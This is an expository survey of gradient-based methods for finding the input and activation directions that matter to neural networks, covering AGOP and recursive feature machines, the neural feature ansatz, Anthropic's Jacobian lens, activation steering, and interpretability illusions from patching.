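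*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extended the RFM method to large tables. It splits the data at the median along the leading AGOP direction, repeats this within each part until the parts are small enough, and fits a separate RFM to each. It had the lowest error of 32 methods across 100 regression datasets and ranked third on classification.

Local fits can also make the directions clearer. In one synthetic test, the output depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single RFM would only show that all seven inputs matter. xRFM first split on x₀ and then found the right three inputs on each side. In Xiong and colleagues' similar test, exact gradients gave no weight to the inputs that controlled the switch. A kernel predictor is continuous, so it probably turns the jump into a steep slope that the AGOP can detect.

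Beaglehole and colleagues ranked inputs by the diagonal of the AGOP, which contains the mean squared slopes νᵢ, and used the leading eigenvectors to see which inputs act together. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) interprets the diagonal in the same way for image classifiers. The xRFM examples include:

- **House prices in California:** longitude was the most important input, which fits with higher prices near the coast.
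- **Tree species:** elevation and the distances to roads and to fire points ranked highest.
- **Taxi tips in New York:** the pickup location mattered in one part of the data and less in another.
- **Breast cancer:** the mean number of concave points had the largest diagonal entry, but the variability of compactness had the largest weight in the leading eigenvector.

The first three are plausible, but that is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. The breast cancer result also shows that the two ways of reading the matrix can disagree about which input matters most, just as truncating an activity score can change a ranking. Beaglehole and colleagues did not run a replacement test like the one with lips and eyes, and they leave a comparison with Shapley values and other established scores to future work.

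### Why repeated reweighting finds few directions

RFM is easiest to analyse when the predictor is linear. Suppose the only data is one equation,

2z₁ + z₂ = 2,

and we want a solution in which few coefficients are nonzero. The smallest solution, in the sense of squared length, is (0.8, 0.4). Linear RFM then rescales each coefficient's input according to its current size and solves again. With the square root of the AGOP as the new weights, the solutions are

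(0.8, 0.4) → (0.941, 0.118) → (0.996, 0.008) → (1.000, 0.00003).

The next round applies a lower penalty to larger coefficients and a higher one to smaller coefficients, so small differences grow until one coefficient dominates. The method cannot test whether the result matches the z that produced the data, so it would still approach (1, 0) if the data came from z = (0, 2), which also satisfies the equation.

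The same idea works for recovering a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements, such as a table with missing entries. A matrix has low rank if a few directions span all its rows. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that linear RFM is a version of iteratively reweighted least squares, an established algorithm, so known guarantees for that algorithm apply to it. Linear RFM settles on solutions that satisfy the measurements under a penalty on the matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its main directions. An AGOP exponent of ¼ penalises their sum, and an exponent of ½ penalises their logarithms, which favours low rank more strongly.

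With exponents of at least ¼ and below ½, RFM favours the same solutions as deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, when those networks fit the data with the smallest possible weights. But ordinary training doesn't always reach these solutions. The paper cites cases in which small training steps lead linear networks to less sparse ones. A trained network therefore may not find the few directions that RFM is designed to find.

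### How the gradient matrix pulls classes together

In a well-trained classifier, the activations in the last layers often become almost identical for all examples of the same class, and the class averages end up equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues reproduced it with Deep RFM, which builds a network without training its weights by backpropagation. At each layer they did the following:

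1. Fit a kernel machine to the current activations.
2. Multiply the activations by the square root of its AGOP.
3. Pass the result through a layer with random weights.

After 18 such layers, the activations for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) had almost completely collapsed. Multiplying by the AGOP caused all the reduction in variation within classes, and the random layers slightly reversed it. This makes sense because two images of the same class should differ mostly along directions that don't affect the class scores, and the AGOP shrinks those directions.

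The evidence for ordinary networks is less direct. When the initial weights were small, most of the reduction in variation within classes came from the parts of W that determine WᵀW, rather than from the activation functions applied afterwards. Beaglehole and colleagues rely on the ansatz to connect WᵀW to the AGOP, so their explanation holds only where the ansatz does.

### Where the ansatz fails

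The original proofs cover only trained networks with a single training example, a single step of training, or no nonlinearity between two layers. A broader theorem covers deep ReLU networks of unlimited width, but it assumes random later layers and holds for every first-layer matrix W, including untrained ones. It therefore shows when later layers make the two matrices match, but it doesn't show that training causes the match. *AGOP as Explanation* describes the ansatz as proved, which goes well beyond these results.

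The first-layer weights W of a deep network also understate how much directions differ in importance. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that in a linear network with L layers, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. For example, if a network has learned the two outputs 3x₁ and x₂, the eigenvalues of its AGOP are 9 and 1. If the layers share the stretching equally, the eigenvalues of WᵀW have a ratio of 3 with two layers and only 1.55 with five. In both cases, WᵀW and the AGOP still have the same eigenvectors.

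*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) tests ReLU networks on functions that depend on 6 to 12 known directions. The true subspace accounted for 83–90% of the AGOP's eigenvalue total, but only 29–50% of the total for the squared weights, WᵀW. These shares would be equal if WᵀW were proportional to the AGOP, so the test rules out this simplest form of the ansatz for these networks. It does not rule out versions with an exponent. For example, if 8 true directions share 85% of the AGOP's total equally and 100 others share the remaining 15% equally, taking the square root of every eigenvalue lowers the true directions' share to 40%, which is within the range observed for the weights.

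For networks with nonlinear layers, Tansley and colleagues construct examples that fit the training data arbitrarily closely but violate the ansatz. A small case shows how this can happen. One network computes x₁ with two ReLU units, one for x₁ and one for −x₁. Another uses four units, for x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and their negatives, combines them so that x₂ cancels, and halves the result. Both networks return x₁ for every input, so they have the same AGOP, whose only nonzero entry is for x₁. But the diagonal entry of WᵀW for x₂ is zero in the first network and equal to the entry for x₁ in the second, so the second violates the ansatz.

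*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, for a task whose output depends on only one direction of the input, networks that fit the task exactly can have different hidden units but always have the same input average gradient outer product (AGOP). The input AGOP therefore can't show how a network computes its output, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the input.

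### A condition that holds when training ends

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with an equation, which they call FACT. Their co-authors include Mikhail Belkin, who also helped propose the ansatz. They assume that training uses weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² on large weights. When training has converged, the loss plus the penalty has zero slope with respect to W:

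λW + ∂ℒ/∂W = 0,

where ℒ is the average loss. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. Unlike the ansatz, the equation has no adjustable exponent. In networks with five hidden layers trained to convergence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side generally matched WᵀW more closely than the AGOP did.

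To show how far apart the AGOP and the weights can be, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a two-layer network on

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

Nearly every training input was (1, 1, 0, 0), but one in 100,000 came from a distribution in which each entry was equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. At the common input, the formula has a nonzero slope only in x₁ and x₂. Over the data, the mean squared slopes in x₁ and x₂ are about 24 times those in x₃ and x₄. But the term x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient, so the network needs larger weights to compute it. The smallest weights that fit the formula put about 14 times as much squared weight on x₃ and x₄ as on x₁ and x₂, which is the opposite ranking. In the experiment, WᵀW had a similarity below 0.068 to the AGOP and 0.994 to FACT, where 1 is a perfect match.

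The dataset is artificial, but any network can have behaviour that its training data rarely triggers. Such behaviour will contribute almost nothing to an AGOP averaged over that data.

The equation also helps explain why the ansatz usually works. For a common class of kernels, the FACT and AGOP updates in RFM have the same form and differ only in how they measure the similarity of two training examples. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that RFM's average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was 85.2% with FACT and 85.1% with the AGOP. Both versions also showed grokking on addition modulo 61, which works like addition on a clock with 61 hours, and the two similarity measures were almost proportional on that task.

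FACT requires weight decay, and the correlation between its right-hand side and WᵀW stayed low during most of training on CIFAR-10, rising sharply only near the end. The AGOP may therefore be more useful for following how features develop. Because FACT holds at any point where training converges, it also can't be used to predict which of several possible solutions a network will reach.

### Data without shared directions

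A network can have simple slopes at every training example and still have no small active subspace. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry et al., 2026) studies datasets with too few examples, or too little continuity between them, to reveal a common low-dimensional structure. Modular addition is one case, because its inputs are discrete symbols.

They prove that, under a limit on the size of the slopes and offsets, the classifier with the lowest loss on such data has a Jacobian of the form

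J(xᵢ) = cᵢxᵢᵀ

at every training example xᵢ, where cᵢ has one entry per class. Near each example, the class scores change only along the direction of that example. Each Jacobian has just one active direction, but it is a different one for each example. Averaging over the data gives

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖² xᵢxᵢᵀ.

If all the cᵢ have the same length, this is proportional to the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, which doesn't involve the outputs. The active directions are then those along which the inputs are large, much as in principal component analysis. A thousand examples in unrelated directions would give a thousand active directions.

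Real networks approach this condition to different degrees. When Walker and colleagues added more altered copies of the training images to a subset of MNIST, the slopes aligned less with individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the slopes of larger networks aligned more with individual examples. Whether a network has a few shared directions therefore depends on the amount of data and the network's size, as well as the task.

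A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, also became more aligned as it began to generalise on modular addition. Encouraging alignment during training made grokking happen much sooner. This is better evidence that alignment contributes to grokking than the correlation alone. A version of RFM based on the same principle was also more robust to small changes in tabular inputs.

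### Active directions among the weights

One can also hold a network's inputs to their usual distribution and ask which changes to its weights affect the output most. Writing θ for the list of all weights, the matrix becomes

C = E[∇_θf ∇_θfᵀ].

Researchers use the leading active directions in weight space to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. They start from the trained weights θ₀ and consider only weights of the form θ₀ + Vz, where the columns of V are a few of these directions and z contains one coefficient per direction. They then find which values of z are consistent with the data and measure how much the predictions vary across those values.

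Storing the gradients is the main obstacle for large networks. With 500 million weights, 128 gradients take up about 256 gigabytes at four bytes per number. In *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026) assign every weight at random to one of 256 groups, give it a random sign, and allow only changes that move each group together. The 128 gradients then take up about 131 kilobytes. They could therefore find active directions for a network of that size, while the standard method ran out of memory above about 30 million weights.

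On five small regression datasets, compression hardly changed the accuracy or the uncertainty estimates. But random directions did nearly as well as active ones. On an aerofoil dataset, the prediction errors were 4.94 with random directions and 4.93 with compressed active ones. The largest difference, 9.21 against 8.43 on a yacht dataset, was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Active directions had a clearer advantage when compression was much stronger.

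*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) chooses directions by the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. For a single output and squared-error loss, its approximation to the curvature is proportional to the average of ∇_θf ∇_θfᵀ over the data, so it is closely related to C. In one regression problem, two directions out of 2,701 gave intervals that covered at least 90% of the calibration data. Three were enough for a network that predicts the strength of concrete and has about a million weights.

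These numbers are small partly because Edeling and Coveney divide the loss by the number of examples. In standard Bayesian inference, more data makes the weights more certain. Dividing the loss removes this effect and leaves much more uncertainty in each direction, so fewer directions are needed to make the intervals wide enough. With the standard treatment, the first problem needed 31 directions for 50 examples and 43 for 1,000. For the concrete data, even with 50 directions, the intervals covered only about 60% of the calibration data.

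A direction in weight space is also much harder to interpret than one in input space. Edeling and Coveney point out that a network's weights are free parameters with no physical meaning, unlike the parameters of a physics simulator. Even the order of the weights is arbitrary, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the direction's entries without changing the function the network computes.

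## Can the same methods explain a network's internal activations?

Pixels and words are poor units for an explanation. A single pixel means almost nothing, and moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels but not what the photograph shows. Nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a model's output has no derivative with respect to a word. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and an analyst can differentiate the model's output only with respect to those numbers.

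Researchers therefore apply gradient methods to h, the list of activations at an intermediate layer, as Cui and colleagues did with VGG-19. The main change is the input distribution, which is now the distribution of activations that a chosen set of texts or images produces. Moving the activations along some direction may create a combination that no text or image would produce.

### Concept directions from a gradient matrix

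Directions are easier to interpret if they correspond to concepts that already have names, such as toxicity or a writing style. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Boix-Adsera looked for such directions in a study that appeared in *Science* in February 2026, as MIT News reported. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a language model on texts with labels that indicate whether the concept is present, and record the activations at every layer.
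2. At each layer, train an RFM, the kernel predictor that reweights its inputs by its own AGOP, to predict the label from the activations.
3. Take the top eigenvectors of the AGOP as the concept's directions at that layer.
4. To detect the concept in new text, measure the activations along these directions and combine the measurements from all layers in a final predictor.

Step 3 uses the gradients of the RFM, not of the language model. A concept direction therefore shows how an outside predictor can predict the concept from the activations, but the language model may not use that direction.

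The standard alternative is a linear probe, which is a linear or logistic regression on the activations. A probe has the form s(wᵀh), where s is a fixed function, so it is a ridge function and the top eigenvector of its AGOP points along w. An RFM can therefore improve on a probe only if the label depends on the activations in a more complicated way than this. For example, if the label depends on the product h₁h₂ and both activations are standard normal, the best linear fit is constant, but the AGOP of a good nonlinear predictor recovers both directions.

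In practice the nonlinear step often adds little. On HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinated answers, the study's 2025 preprint reports 93.8% for the RFM method and 93.5% for logistic regression. For three other datasets, it reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of true cases found. Each cell below shows the best score among four methods that use an RFM in at least one step, followed by the best among four that use only linear or logistic regression.

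| Dataset | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion | Gemma, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.815 / 0.798 | 0.850 / 0.825 | 0.788 / 0.759 |
| ToxicChat (toxic messages) | 0.729 / 0.687 | 0.751 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.710 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.890 / 0.887 | 0.909 / 0.907 | 0.888 / 0.885 |

The RFM helped somewhat with harmful requests, made almost no difference with untruthful answers, and helped with toxic messages only on the smallest model. The contrast between tasks is sharper with a single layer. There, the RFM beat linear regression on all three models on AgentHarm (0.850 to 0.669 on the largest) but did worse on all three on ToxicChat. Many concepts seem to lie along a direction that an ordinary regression can find.

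Beaglehole and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the language model's output by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations at each layer. With a direction for JavaScript, models asked to restate a Python program wrote it in JavaScript instead. The researchers ran 15 of the translations that a judge model had given full marks. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the fifteenth needed one stray bracket removed. Directions from principal component analysis produced no valid programs, though every method could switch between human languages. The published study covered 512 concepts in five classes, and newer and larger models responded more readily, according to UC San Diego.

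These interventions are evidence that a direction is causal, meaning that moving the activations along it changes the output. But it isn't obvious why a direction that can be used to detect a concept should also work for producing it. Suppose two classes of text differ by 1 in their average value of h₁ and not at all in h₂, and within each class both activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Moving a text from one class to the other takes a step along (1, 0). The best linear classifier uses the weights (1, −0.9), a direction 42° away, because subtracting most of h₂ cancels the variation the two share. Beaglehole and colleagues say it is an open question why one direction so often serves both purposes.

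### The Jacobian lens

A method that needs labelled texts can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) instead computes directions from a language model's derivatives and names each one after a token in the model's vocabulary.

At each token position, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U turns this list into one score per token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. For each layer ℓ, Anthropic's researchers computed

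J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

which is the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ and position t on the final residual stream at position t′. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards.

The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row per token. The row for "spider" is a direction at layer ℓ, and moving the activations along it raises, on average, the score of "spider" at the current position or later in the text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result as the model normally does, multiply by W_U and rank the tokens. The logit lens, an older technique, skips J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. It works well in late layers but produces gibberish in early ones, whose activations are in different coordinates.

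The lens uses an average Jacobian, while the gradient matrix uses an average of squares, so the two can disagree. In the earlier example of x², the slopes average 0 but their squares average 4/3. More generally, write J for the Jacobian on one prompt and J̄ for its average. For any direction v,

E[‖Jv‖²] = ‖J̄v‖² + E[‖(J − J̄)v‖²].

The left-hand side is the mean squared effect of moving along v, which is what an active subspace analysis measures when all outputs have equal weight. The lens captures only the first term on the right. A direction with a large effect in the lens must therefore be active, but one with no effect in the lens may be active too. For example, a direction that reverses the answer to a question raises "yes" on some prompts and lowers it on others, and the lens misses it if these effects balance.

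Anthropic averages the slopes to separate a general tendency to produce a word from how a particular prompt uses the concept. This works well for finding concepts that the model could put into words, but less well for finding every direction that matters.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Anthropic uses the name J-space for the set of activations that the lens can describe. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions can span the whole stream, even though the name suggests a low-dimensional subspace. Removing the part of an activation outside their span might therefore change nothing.

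The J-space is small in another sense. It contains only sparse combinations, which are sums of a few lens directions (usually at most 25) with no negative weights. For example, if we take three directions in a plane and allow only one at a time, we get three rays from the origin. The rays span the plane, but they don't form a subspace, because adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point on neither. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be about 6 × 10⁹⁹ ways to choose 25 directions, and each choice gives one small piece of the J-space.

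The researchers measured the limit of 25 by adding lens directions to their description of an activation until the next one improved it less than a random direction of the same size, according to *J-Space* (2026), an independent article on the method. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 directions. The resulting description accounted for at most about 10% of the activations' variance.

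A component with little variance can still have a large effect, as the active subspace method assumes. Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by instructing it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens directions for "soccer" and "rugby" in the activations changed the answer from soccer to rugby. To compare the J-space with everything else, the researchers estimated each concept's direction separately, using the activations just before the model replied to a request to describe that concept. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder.

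| Part used for the exchange | Replacement item reached the five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% |
| Concept direction, part inside the J-space | 59% |
| Concept direction, remainder | 5% |

The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length, so the test compares the two parts' effects per unit of length, not at their natural sizes. A part with 6–7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole direction. But when the researchers also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero, so any effect it had on the answer had passed through the J-space.

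Lens directions affect words by construction, so their effect on the named item isn't surprising. Their effects on intermediate steps are more informative. When the model was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the question or the answer. *J-Space* reports that such replacements produced the expected new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change.

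Exchanging Spanish for French made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A direction can therefore matter for one kind of output and hardly at all for another, as Zahm and colleagues found with the diffusion equation.

### What outside researchers found

Anthropic published invited commentaries on the paper, including one by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a shared form that many later computations can use, but he considers the lens only an approximation of that form. The lens has no single direction for a concept that needs several tokens,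 and averaging over ordinary text makes its other directions noisy.

Nanda's group repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They got similar results on tasks with several languages and with misspelled words, and a weak positive effect on the naming task. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, though Nanda says the smaller model's abilities or mistakes by his group may explain this.

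The experiment on chains of facts raised a more basic difficulty. In a phrase such as "the capital of the country that makes champagne", France is the intermediate step and Paris is the final answer. Exchanging the final answer worked better at every point than exchanging the intermediate step, even though one would expect the model to find France first. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, changing one also changes the other, so a successful exchange of the intermediate step doesn't prove that the model went through it. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude, because exchanging the intermediate step worked much better in Claude's middle layers.

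The vocabulary also limits what the lens can find. Qwen's includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, the lens ranked tokens meaning "what does this mean" highly. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns in a small set of hand-picked prompts. An English vocabulary has no single token for this phrase, so the lens could miss the same concept in a model with an English vocabulary.

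Nanda recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses but doesn't expect it to confirm them. He expects it to miss important concepts and produce many false positives. The lens is also fairly easy to compute, since ten prompts gave results almost as good as 1,000 did in Anthropic's own tests. *J-Space* tests the lens on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using a prompt about an animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before a related word appeared in the logit lens, but this is a single example.

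### Dropping directions that later layers ignore

The Jacobian lens looks for directions that affect words. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, look for all the directions at one layer that affect the next. They describe a whole network in new coordinates, starting from the output:

1. At each layer, run a principal component analysis of the activations, drop the directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal spread and zero correlation.
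2. Compute the Jacobian from these rescaled activations to the new coordinates of the next layer, for every example in the data.
3. Stack the Jacobians on top of one another, and take the directions that the combined matrix stretches most. Drop those it sends almost to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its stretch factor, and move back one layer.

Step 3 is an active subspace analysis with several outputs, because the directions are the eigenvectors of the average of JᵀJ. Step 1 removes the dependence on units. Multiplying by the stretch factor in step 4 carries information about importance backwards, so a direction is dropped if it affects only coordinates that later layers don't use.

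Bushnaq and colleagues compared these coordinates with principal components. They trained five small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which such networks do by computing waves of several frequencies. Across the five networks, about 14 principal components in the middle layer had no apparent effect on the output, compared with 3 of the new coordinates. But the new coordinates were no more likely to represent a single frequency. In four of the five networks, the number that did was the same as for principal components or slightly lower.

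The clearest success was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In each layer, a single direction separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Given a random animal and a random vehicle, the last layer's direction alone was enough to tell which was which 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the network's full output. The network needed only about 25 connections between each pair of layers to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy.

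To test this interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The replacement gives the network part of the correct answer, so the rise is good evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. It is weaker evidence that the direction does nothing else, since the animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along it.

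The method didn't work well on language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions mostly tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning, and neither did most principal components. With either set of coordinates, removing 80–95% of the connections between layers increased prediction error by an amount the researchers call relatively large. They conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

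One possible reason is that the method allows at most one direction per dimension. If three concepts correspond to directions 120° apart in a plane, no two perpendicular axes can represent them separately. A language model that stores thousands of concepts in a few hundred dimensions would have this problem on a much larger scale. The J-space avoids it by allowing many more directions than dimensions, but then a single list of active directions no longer describes the whole layer.

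### Directions that are both active and used

A direction with a steep slope doesn't help explain a prediction if the activations never vary along it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines slopes with activations. It starts from a method that divides an image classifier's score among a layer's activations, giving each activation aᵢ a contribution aᵢcᵢ. In the simplest case, cᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to aᵢ.

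Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the subspace that contains the largest total contribution. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, it maximises

E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)],

and the solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of E[acᵀ + caᵀ]. Principal component analysis, if we don't subtract the mean, uses E[aaᵀ] instead, and the active subspace method uses E[ccᵀ]. With one input, uniform between −1 and 1, these averages are easy to compare:

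| Average | Method | f = x | f = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared activation | Principal components | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Slope | Jacobian lens | 1 | 0 |
| Squared slope | Active subspace | 1 | 4/3 |
| Activation times slope | PRCA | 0 | 2/3 |

The lens misses f = x² because the function's slopes cancel, and PRCA misses f = x because the contributions of positive and negative inputs cancel. Contributions are less likely to cancel in an image classifier whose activations are never negative, but they still can if the slopes change sign.

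PRCA gives one subspace for a class, but images may belong to the same class for different reasons. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several perpendicular subspaces, favoring divisions in which each subspace contributes a lot on some images and little on others. The analyst can then trace each subspace's contribution back to the pixels to get separate heat maps instead of one mixed map. The analyst still has to look at the maps and decide what the subspaces represent.

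### Jacobians for single prompts

Averages can hide what happens on one prompt, so some researchers study each prompt's Jacobian separately. For certain networks this describes the output exactly. If a network uses only ReLU units and adds no constants, doubling the input doubles the output, and f(x) = J(x)x. For example, the function

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

has the gradient (1, 0) at the input (3, 1), and multiplying the two gives the correct output, 3. At (1, 3) the gradient is (0, 1), and the output is again 3. Each input has one active direction, but the average over both inputs has two.

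Language models contain other nonlinear steps, such as the rescaling between layers. A commenter on Nanda's review describes handling these in Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B by treating certain nonlinear factors as constants, fixed at their values for a given prompt. The rest of the computation is then linear, and the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output exactly. The input directions that these matrices stretch most tend to correspond to tokens like those in the prompt, and the matching output directions tend to correspond to candidates for the next token.

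Matrices that reproduce the output exactly for one prompt may not predict how the output changes when the prompt changes. Suppose we write x² as x times x and hold the second factor constant at 3. The slope is then 3, and at x = 3 this gives the correct output, 9. But the true slope at that point is 6. Increasing x to 3.1 raises the output by 0.61, while the fixed slope predicts 0.3.

If a prompt's matrix has only a few large stretch factors, the output for that prompt depends on few directions of the input, but those directions may differ from prompt to prompt. Walker and colleagues' classifiers are an extreme case, with a different active direction for each training example. An analyst who finds few directions for each prompt still needs to compare them across prompts before concluding that the model has a shared low-dimensional structure.

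### Changing the output through an unused pathway

Interventions seem to give the strongest evidence that a direction matters, because they change the network and measure the result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how they can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that takes one number x, computes three activations and combines them:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

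The first activation contains x, but no later computation uses it. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third contributes to the output.

An analyst tests a direction by patching, which means running the network on two inputs and replacing the first run's value along that direction with the second's. For inputs 1 and 5, the first run's activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching along (1, 1, 0) changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This doesn't prove that the network represents x along that direction, even though the output changes as if it did. The direction doesn't involve the third activation. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first activation and transfers part of it to the second, which the network otherwise never uses.

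Fully replacing the first two activations changes them to 5 and 0, but the third stays at 1 and so does the output. Patching the whole plane therefore has no effect, even though patching one direction inside it has the full effect.

Searching for the direction with the largest effect makes such mistakes more likely. In the toy network, patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the output by the difference between the activations along v times the output's slope along v. This change is largest for v ≈ (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), where the output goes from 1 to about 9.3 instead of 5, or 2.08 times the true difference. PRCA maximises a product of the same form, so its leading direction in this network also mixes the unused activations with the one the network uses.

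The Jacobian lens would have a related problem here. The output's slope is (0, 2, 1) everywhere, and its dot product with the activations correctly gives x. But if the analyst adds a multiple of this direction to the activations, four fifths of the resulting change in output passes through the second activation. It can therefore be safe to read from a direction but not to change the activations along it. Nanda similarly expects the lens's errors to cause more trouble in interventions than in reading.

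Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Patching one direction in the hidden activations of one layer changed the answer substantially, although replacing all of those activations had little effect. Most of the patch's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later computations ignore. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same check, so not every successful patch was misleading.

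In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad and can reject intuitive and desirable explanations. The toy network shows why a direction's unused part is not enough reason to reject it. Patching along (1, 0, 1) is a natural intervention because it replaces all three activations with the ones the network computes for the other input, yet 90% of that direction's squared length has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

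## When does a low-dimensional reduction count as an explanation?

An analyst who finds one or two active directions may conclude that people can now understand the model. That conclusion rests on four premises, where W₁ᵀx stands for the active variables and g for the function fitted to them:

1. The model's output is close to g(W₁ᵀx).
2. A person can read W₁ᵀx, because the weighted combinations correspond to something recognisable.
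3. A person can grasp g.
4. The approximation holds in the cases that matter.

If all four premises hold, a person can predict the output for a new input and say what would change it. This understanding is limited, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways, but it is what most users of a simulator want. The solar cell model comes close to meeting all four, because a physicist can derive its weights by hand. In other models, any one premise can fail while the other three hold.

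### Is the output close to g(W₁ᵀx)?

In *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020) object to explanations fitted to a finished black box because they only approximate the model, and it is hard to guarantee how good the approximation is. Active subspaces do come with a guarantee, since the discarded eigenvalues bound the mean squared error of the low-dimensional approximation g. But this doesn't limit how much explanation is lost, because the mean squared error can be small even if g is often wrong about the cases a user cares about.

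Suppose a model's output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is unsafe when it exceeds a limit of 3. The output is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. The first is reproduced by g from the active variables, and the second comes from the discarded directions.

| Share of variance that g reproduces | Inputs that g puts on the wrong side of the median | Breaches of the limit that g misses |
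|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 57% |
| 95% | 7% | 39% |
| 99% | 3% | 15% |

An engineer can correct for this by leaving a margin. In the last row, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.1, so treating every prediction above 2.7 as a possible breach would catch more than 99% of actual breaches. This works because the remainder has the same spread everywhere in this example, which a small mean squared error doesn't guarantee. If the mean squared error is 1% of the variance, at most 1% of inputs can have errors larger than the output's standard deviation, but those errors can be of any size if they are rare enough.

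Palar and colleagues warn against confusing explanation with validation, because explanation methods help people interpret a surrogate, while validation and uncertainty quantification measure how wrong it is. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Neural mass models simulate the average activity of populations of neurons, and one of those in the paper simulates epileptic seizures. Its leading active combination of parameters could be estimated from its simulated recordings, accounting for about 96% of the combination's variance. But the simulator did not reproduce the main features of real recordings from patients, so a clear account of how its output depends on its parameters doesn't explain those patients' seizures.

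### Can a person read the directions?

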